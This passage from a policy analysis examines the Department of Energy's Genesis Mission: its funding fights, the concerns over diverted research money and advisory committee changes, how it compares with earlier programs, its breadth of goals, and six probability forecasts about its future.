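The administration never requested money for the Genesis Mission by name, but it did request $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would coordinate the Department of Energy's Genesis work. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the money would have supported quantum computing and three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. It would have been transferred from funds that Congress had already provided for hydrogen projects under Biden.

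Both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices. The department is operating under a stopgap funding measure that expires on December 11, 2026.

### The dispute over diverted research money

Scientists worried about the mission's effect on other research almost from the start. When the department created the AI office in November 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that officials would form it by taking parts of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The 2027 budget request gave those fears a firmer basis, since it would cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, to $7.14 billion. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists cuts of $151 million to particle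 physics research and $120 million to the operation and maintenance of nuclear physics programs.

In a November interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The enacted budgets partly support him. Congress provided $861 million for particle physics research in fiscal 2026, slightly more than the year before, although the administration had sought a 14 percent cut to the whole Office of Science. But officials can steer more of a budget line toward AI without changing its size. IFP found that most of the mission's early money came from regular appropriations, including funding for existing Office of Science work, and from money that laboratories set aside for their own research.

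Both sides may therefore be describing the same transactions. Nobody loses money when a laboratory's existing AI project becomes a Genesis project, but a particle physicist does when their grant goes to an AI team instead. The published totals do not separate these two cases. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a former OSTP chief of staff under Biden, said more broadly that the mission should not replace other agencies' research.

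### A law for the mission, and new advisers

In June, Gil told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress provided more research money and passed a bipartisan law establishing it (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November he was still trying to persuade members to make the mission "their own". Democrats will lead the next Senate (AIP, *The Week of Nov 23, 2026*, 2026), so he will soon have to persuade different people. House Democrats want to reverse what they see as the administration's damage to science, but they also want to pursue bipartisan priorities (Daniel, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee*, 2026).

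The Energy Department has also replaced six advisory committees, each devoted to a field such as fusion or particle physics, with a single one whose members Gil appoints (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*). In March 2026 Gil asked the new committee for a ten-year Genesis roadmap by July (Gil, 2026). One of the subcommittee's leaders came from Google DeepMind, and its fusion group included an executive from AMD, which sells chips for AI. These people know the technology well, but their companies could benefit from what they recommend.

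Former advisers doubt that the new committee has enough expertise to plan for whole fields. Only eight of its 22 members had served on the old committees, and none came from the one for nuclear science (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*). AIP reported in late November that the committee was reverting to an earlier structure. Under either structure, it advises the department on what to do next and is not an independent evaluator.

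### FASST and the National AI Research Resource

Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), which the Energy Department proposed under Biden, is one of the two earlier programs most similar to the Genesis Mission. Like Genesis, it would have used the national laboratories' data and computers to build scientific AI. IFP notes that it never got beyond the planning stage. Two senators introduced a bill for it in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it.

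The National AI Research Resource, a computing program for academic researchers, continued after Biden's AI order ended. A federal task force recommended in January 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress didn't, so a year later the NSF started a pilot with resources from agencies and companies.

Genesis has already gone further than FASST by signing up partners and selecting projects. Its funding looks more like that of the research resource, which also depends on existing budgets and donated computing. The research resource kept its name through a change of party but never reached the size its planners wanted. This suggests that an AI-for-science program of this kind is more likely to survive than to grow.

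### How many goals is too many?

IFP's main criticism is that the mission has too many goals. The Manhattan Project had one, while Genesis has 26 challenges ranging from fusion energy to predicting water supplies and digitizing old nuclear records. The first large competition made the goals less clear by listing 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

The department is also building a platform for scientists in general, which is a different job. An AI model for nuclear cleanup needs the experts and records of one laboratory in South Carolina, while a general tool for materials science needs data, computers and robotic equipment from many laboratories working together. IFP wants the department to decide which job comes first, choose a handful of challenges and give each a measurable outcome. It cites the nuclear energy challenge, where officials aim to halve schedules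 and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent.

IFP itself makes the best political argument for breadth. The 17 national laboratories do different work in different states, and members of Congress may resist funding a mission that leaves theirs out. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* defends the mission's high ambition by arguing that China is matching or overtaking American research in some areas. Breadth also has a scientific argument, since nobody knows which fields AI will speed up most, and it could be sensible to try many and drop the weak ones.

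Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines for a similar reason, but all six served the same goal, so one success could make up for another's failure. The Genesis Mission's targets serve different goals, and a better water forecast can't make up for a failed fusion plant. This breadth probably helps the mission keep its supporters and improves its chance of meeting at least one target, but it also makes the headline goal harder to judge and spreads limited money thinly.

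The advisory subcommittee has moved toward fewer goals. *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presented three examples: the first American fusion pilot plant by 2035, a domestic supply of permanent magnets, and biology that scientists can measure, predict and manufacture on demand. The fusion target is the easiest to check. For magnets, the subcommittee proposed ten times fewer experiments, model confidence above 80 percent and 75 percent autonomy in routine experiments, but a laboratory could meet all three targets without producing a marketable magnet.

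### Six forecasts

Each question below has a rule for settling it. Each forecast starts from the rate in past cases, with adjustments for what is known about Genesis.

| The answer is yes if | Starting rate | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 30, 2027, Congress enacts a fiscal 2027 law that names at least $100 million for Genesis, in its text or official explanatory statement | 58% | 55% | 40–65% |
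| On January 31, 2030, the Energy Department still lists Genesis by name as an active program | 62% | 65% | 50–75% |
| By January 31, 2029, the public can read separate annual reports for 2026, 2027 and 2028 | 50% | 25% | 15–40% |
| By December 31, 2028, GAO or the National Academies publishes an assessment of Genesis as a whole | 61% | 70% | 55–80% |
| By December 31, 2030, outside data confirm that the department has met a numerical target in one of its 26 challenges | 19% | 35% | 15–55% |
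| By December 31, 2036, GAO, the National Academies or a federal statistical agency estimates that American research productivity at least doubled from 2025 to 2035 | 13% | 7% | 2–15% |

The adjustments are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

### Money in 2027

Ten of the seventeen initiatives received substantial dedicated funding early on, which gives a rate of 58 percent under the small-sample formula. That rate is probably too high for a typical new program, because initiatives that Congress ignored are easy to forget.

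The budget calendar gives a second estimate. The Energy Department ran on a full-year stopgap in four of the last 20 fiscal years (2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025). The change of Senate control makes another more likely, since Democrats may prefer to wait until they have more power. A reasonable estimate of the chance of a regular spending law is therefore about 70 percent. If one passes, there is perhaps a 75 percent chance that it keeps at least $100 million for Genesis, because the Senate draft allows more than four times that amount. Multiplying the two gives 53 percent, and a small allowance for a stopgap that makes an exception for Genesis raises it to 55 percent.

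The Senate's $467.8 million is a ceiling, so the department could spend less, and the money could come from research it already funds. If the question counted only money that officials had to spend on Genesis, the forecast would fall to about 30 percent. If Congress passed a full-year stopgap without an exception, the answer to both versions of the question would be no.

### Survival into 2030

A new president will take office in January 2029, so this question is mostly about how that administration treats the mission. Sixteen of the seventeen initiatives still had open goals when a president of the other party took over. Ten of those sixteen kept their names for at least another year. The other six were the Super Collider, the Space Exploration Initiative, the vehicle partnership, the American Competitiveness Initiative, Operation Warp Speed and Constellation. Constellation is a borderline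 case, because Obama proposed canceling it just over a year into his term.

The starting rate is 62 percent, or ten of sixteen. Genesis has no statute, and agencies created by executive action end sooner than those Congress creates, so 55 percent is more reasonable if a Democrat wins in 2028. If a Republican wins, 85 percent seems fair. If both parties are equally likely to win, the forecast is 70 percent, and a small chance that the program ends before the election lowers it to about 65 percent.

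The Genesis Mission is more likely to be renamed than cancelled. A Democratic administration already wanted an AI program at the Energy Department, which it called FASST, so a future one could keep the Genesis platform and teams under a new name.

### Reports and outside evaluation

Nearly half of the agencies that researchers examined in 2022 had not published their required lists of AI uses, so the chance that the department will publish the first Genesis report is at best about 50 percent. Each time it publishes a report, the chance that it will publish the next is perhaps 80 percent. The chance that it will publish all three is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 percent. The forecast is lower, at 25 percent, because the secretary has no duty to publish the reports. He is much more likely to send all three to the president privately, but outsiders may be unable to confirm that he did.

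An outside evaluation is more likely than a full set of reports because the administration doesn't control it. Of the eight initiatives whose first outside review has a clear date, five received one within about three years of launch: the 1991 computing program, the vehicle partnership, nanotechnology, the weapons laboratories' computers and Warp Speed. The first reviews of the 2015 computing order, the quantum initiative and the Materials Genome Initiative took longer.

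Based on that record, the forecast is 61 percent. It rises to 70 percent because Democratic committee leaders will have good reason to ask GAO for an audit, and one that begins in 2027 could be finished by the end of 2028. The Department of Energy's *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee* sets out four studies due between March and September 2027, but these won't count because they concern future investments and policies.

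An audit would probably not measure research productivity, even though doubling it is the mission's main promise. There is perhaps a 10 percent chance that any outside body will measure it by 2028.

### Meeting one numerical target

Agencies met about 19 percent of checkable goals on time, using the small-sample estimate. If five Genesis challenges had numerical targets and each had an independent 19 percent chance of success, the chance of meeting at least one target would be 1 − 0.81⁵, or 65 percent. Because the challenges share a platform, a budget and many of the same staff, their outcomes are not independent, and 45 percent is more realistic. Outsiders would also need a starting figure and published results to confirm a success. If the chance of having both is 75 percent, the chance of a confirmed success is about 35 percent.

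The nuclear target is unlikely to be met first, because confirming that operating costs have halved would take years of records from working reactors. A target for speeding up a simulation is more likely to be met first, because the laboratories can test it themselves and past goals for computer speed have often been met.

Some goals that officials mention outside the 26 challenges are easier to check. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil spoke of quantum computers no longer being prone to errors by 2028 and of commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. These goals don't count toward this question, but missing the 2028 quantum date would be a reason to lower the forecast.

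### Doubling research productivity

Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated that research productivity across the American economy had been halving about every 13 years, meaning that it took more and more researchers to produce the same rate of growth. AI could reverse this decline, but a forecaster should not assume it will. A forecast of 35 percent that productivity doubles by a sensible measure is defensible, as is anything from 15 to 60 percent.

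The bigger obstacle is that somebody has to measure the result. None of the three earlier outcome goals could be checked, which gives a starting rate of 13 percent. Researchers could still reconstruct a 2025 baseline from records of spending, patents and economic growth, so a 20 percent chance of an accepted estimate seems fair. Multiplying 20 percent by 35 percent gives 7 percent. Without a published estimate the answer is no, even if science has improved enormously, so the low figure mostly reflects the missing baseline.

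Measuring only output per dollar could also make a program look successful when its total output has fallen. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 useful results for $100 million, and Congress cuts its budget to $40 million. If the laboratory keeps its best teams and still produces 80 results, its output per dollar doubles even though total output falls by 20. Productivity estimates should therefore be reported with total output, especially while the administration is asking for cuts to the Office of Science.

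The department could fix most of this now by choosing a few measures, such as the time from funding to a confirmed result in each challenge area, and publishing their 2025 values. If it did so by the end of 2027, the forecast should rise to about 20 percent.

### AI companies and the credit for faster science

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that Genesis caused it. Private companies lead in developing scientific AI, according to IFP, and have invested more than $100 billion in new data centers. If their products make scientists everywhere more productive, the goal could be met without the mission contributing much.

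Credit for AI advances in science can be hard to assign. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began at an Energy Department laboratory and that the department still helps support. The government's contribution came decades earlier, and nobody planned it as an AI project. Some of the mission's most valuable work may likewise be supporting work, such as cleaning up old data so that AI models can use it, and its benefits may arrive after 2035.

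A comparison with other countries would give a rough upper limit on the mission's share of any productivity gain. If American productivity doubled by 2035 while similar countries with the same commercial AI tools improved by 80 percent, Genesis could explain at most about a fifth of the American gain, and other differences between the countries might explain some of that.

Officials could test the Genesis Mission's effect by comparing teams that narrowly won awards with teams that narrowly lost. The two groups would have similar ability and could buy the same commercial AI, so any difference in how quickly they produced confirmed results would mostly come from the mission. The test would work only if the Department of Energy kept applicants' scores and tracked the losing teams too, and it would miss any benefit those teams got from the shared platform.
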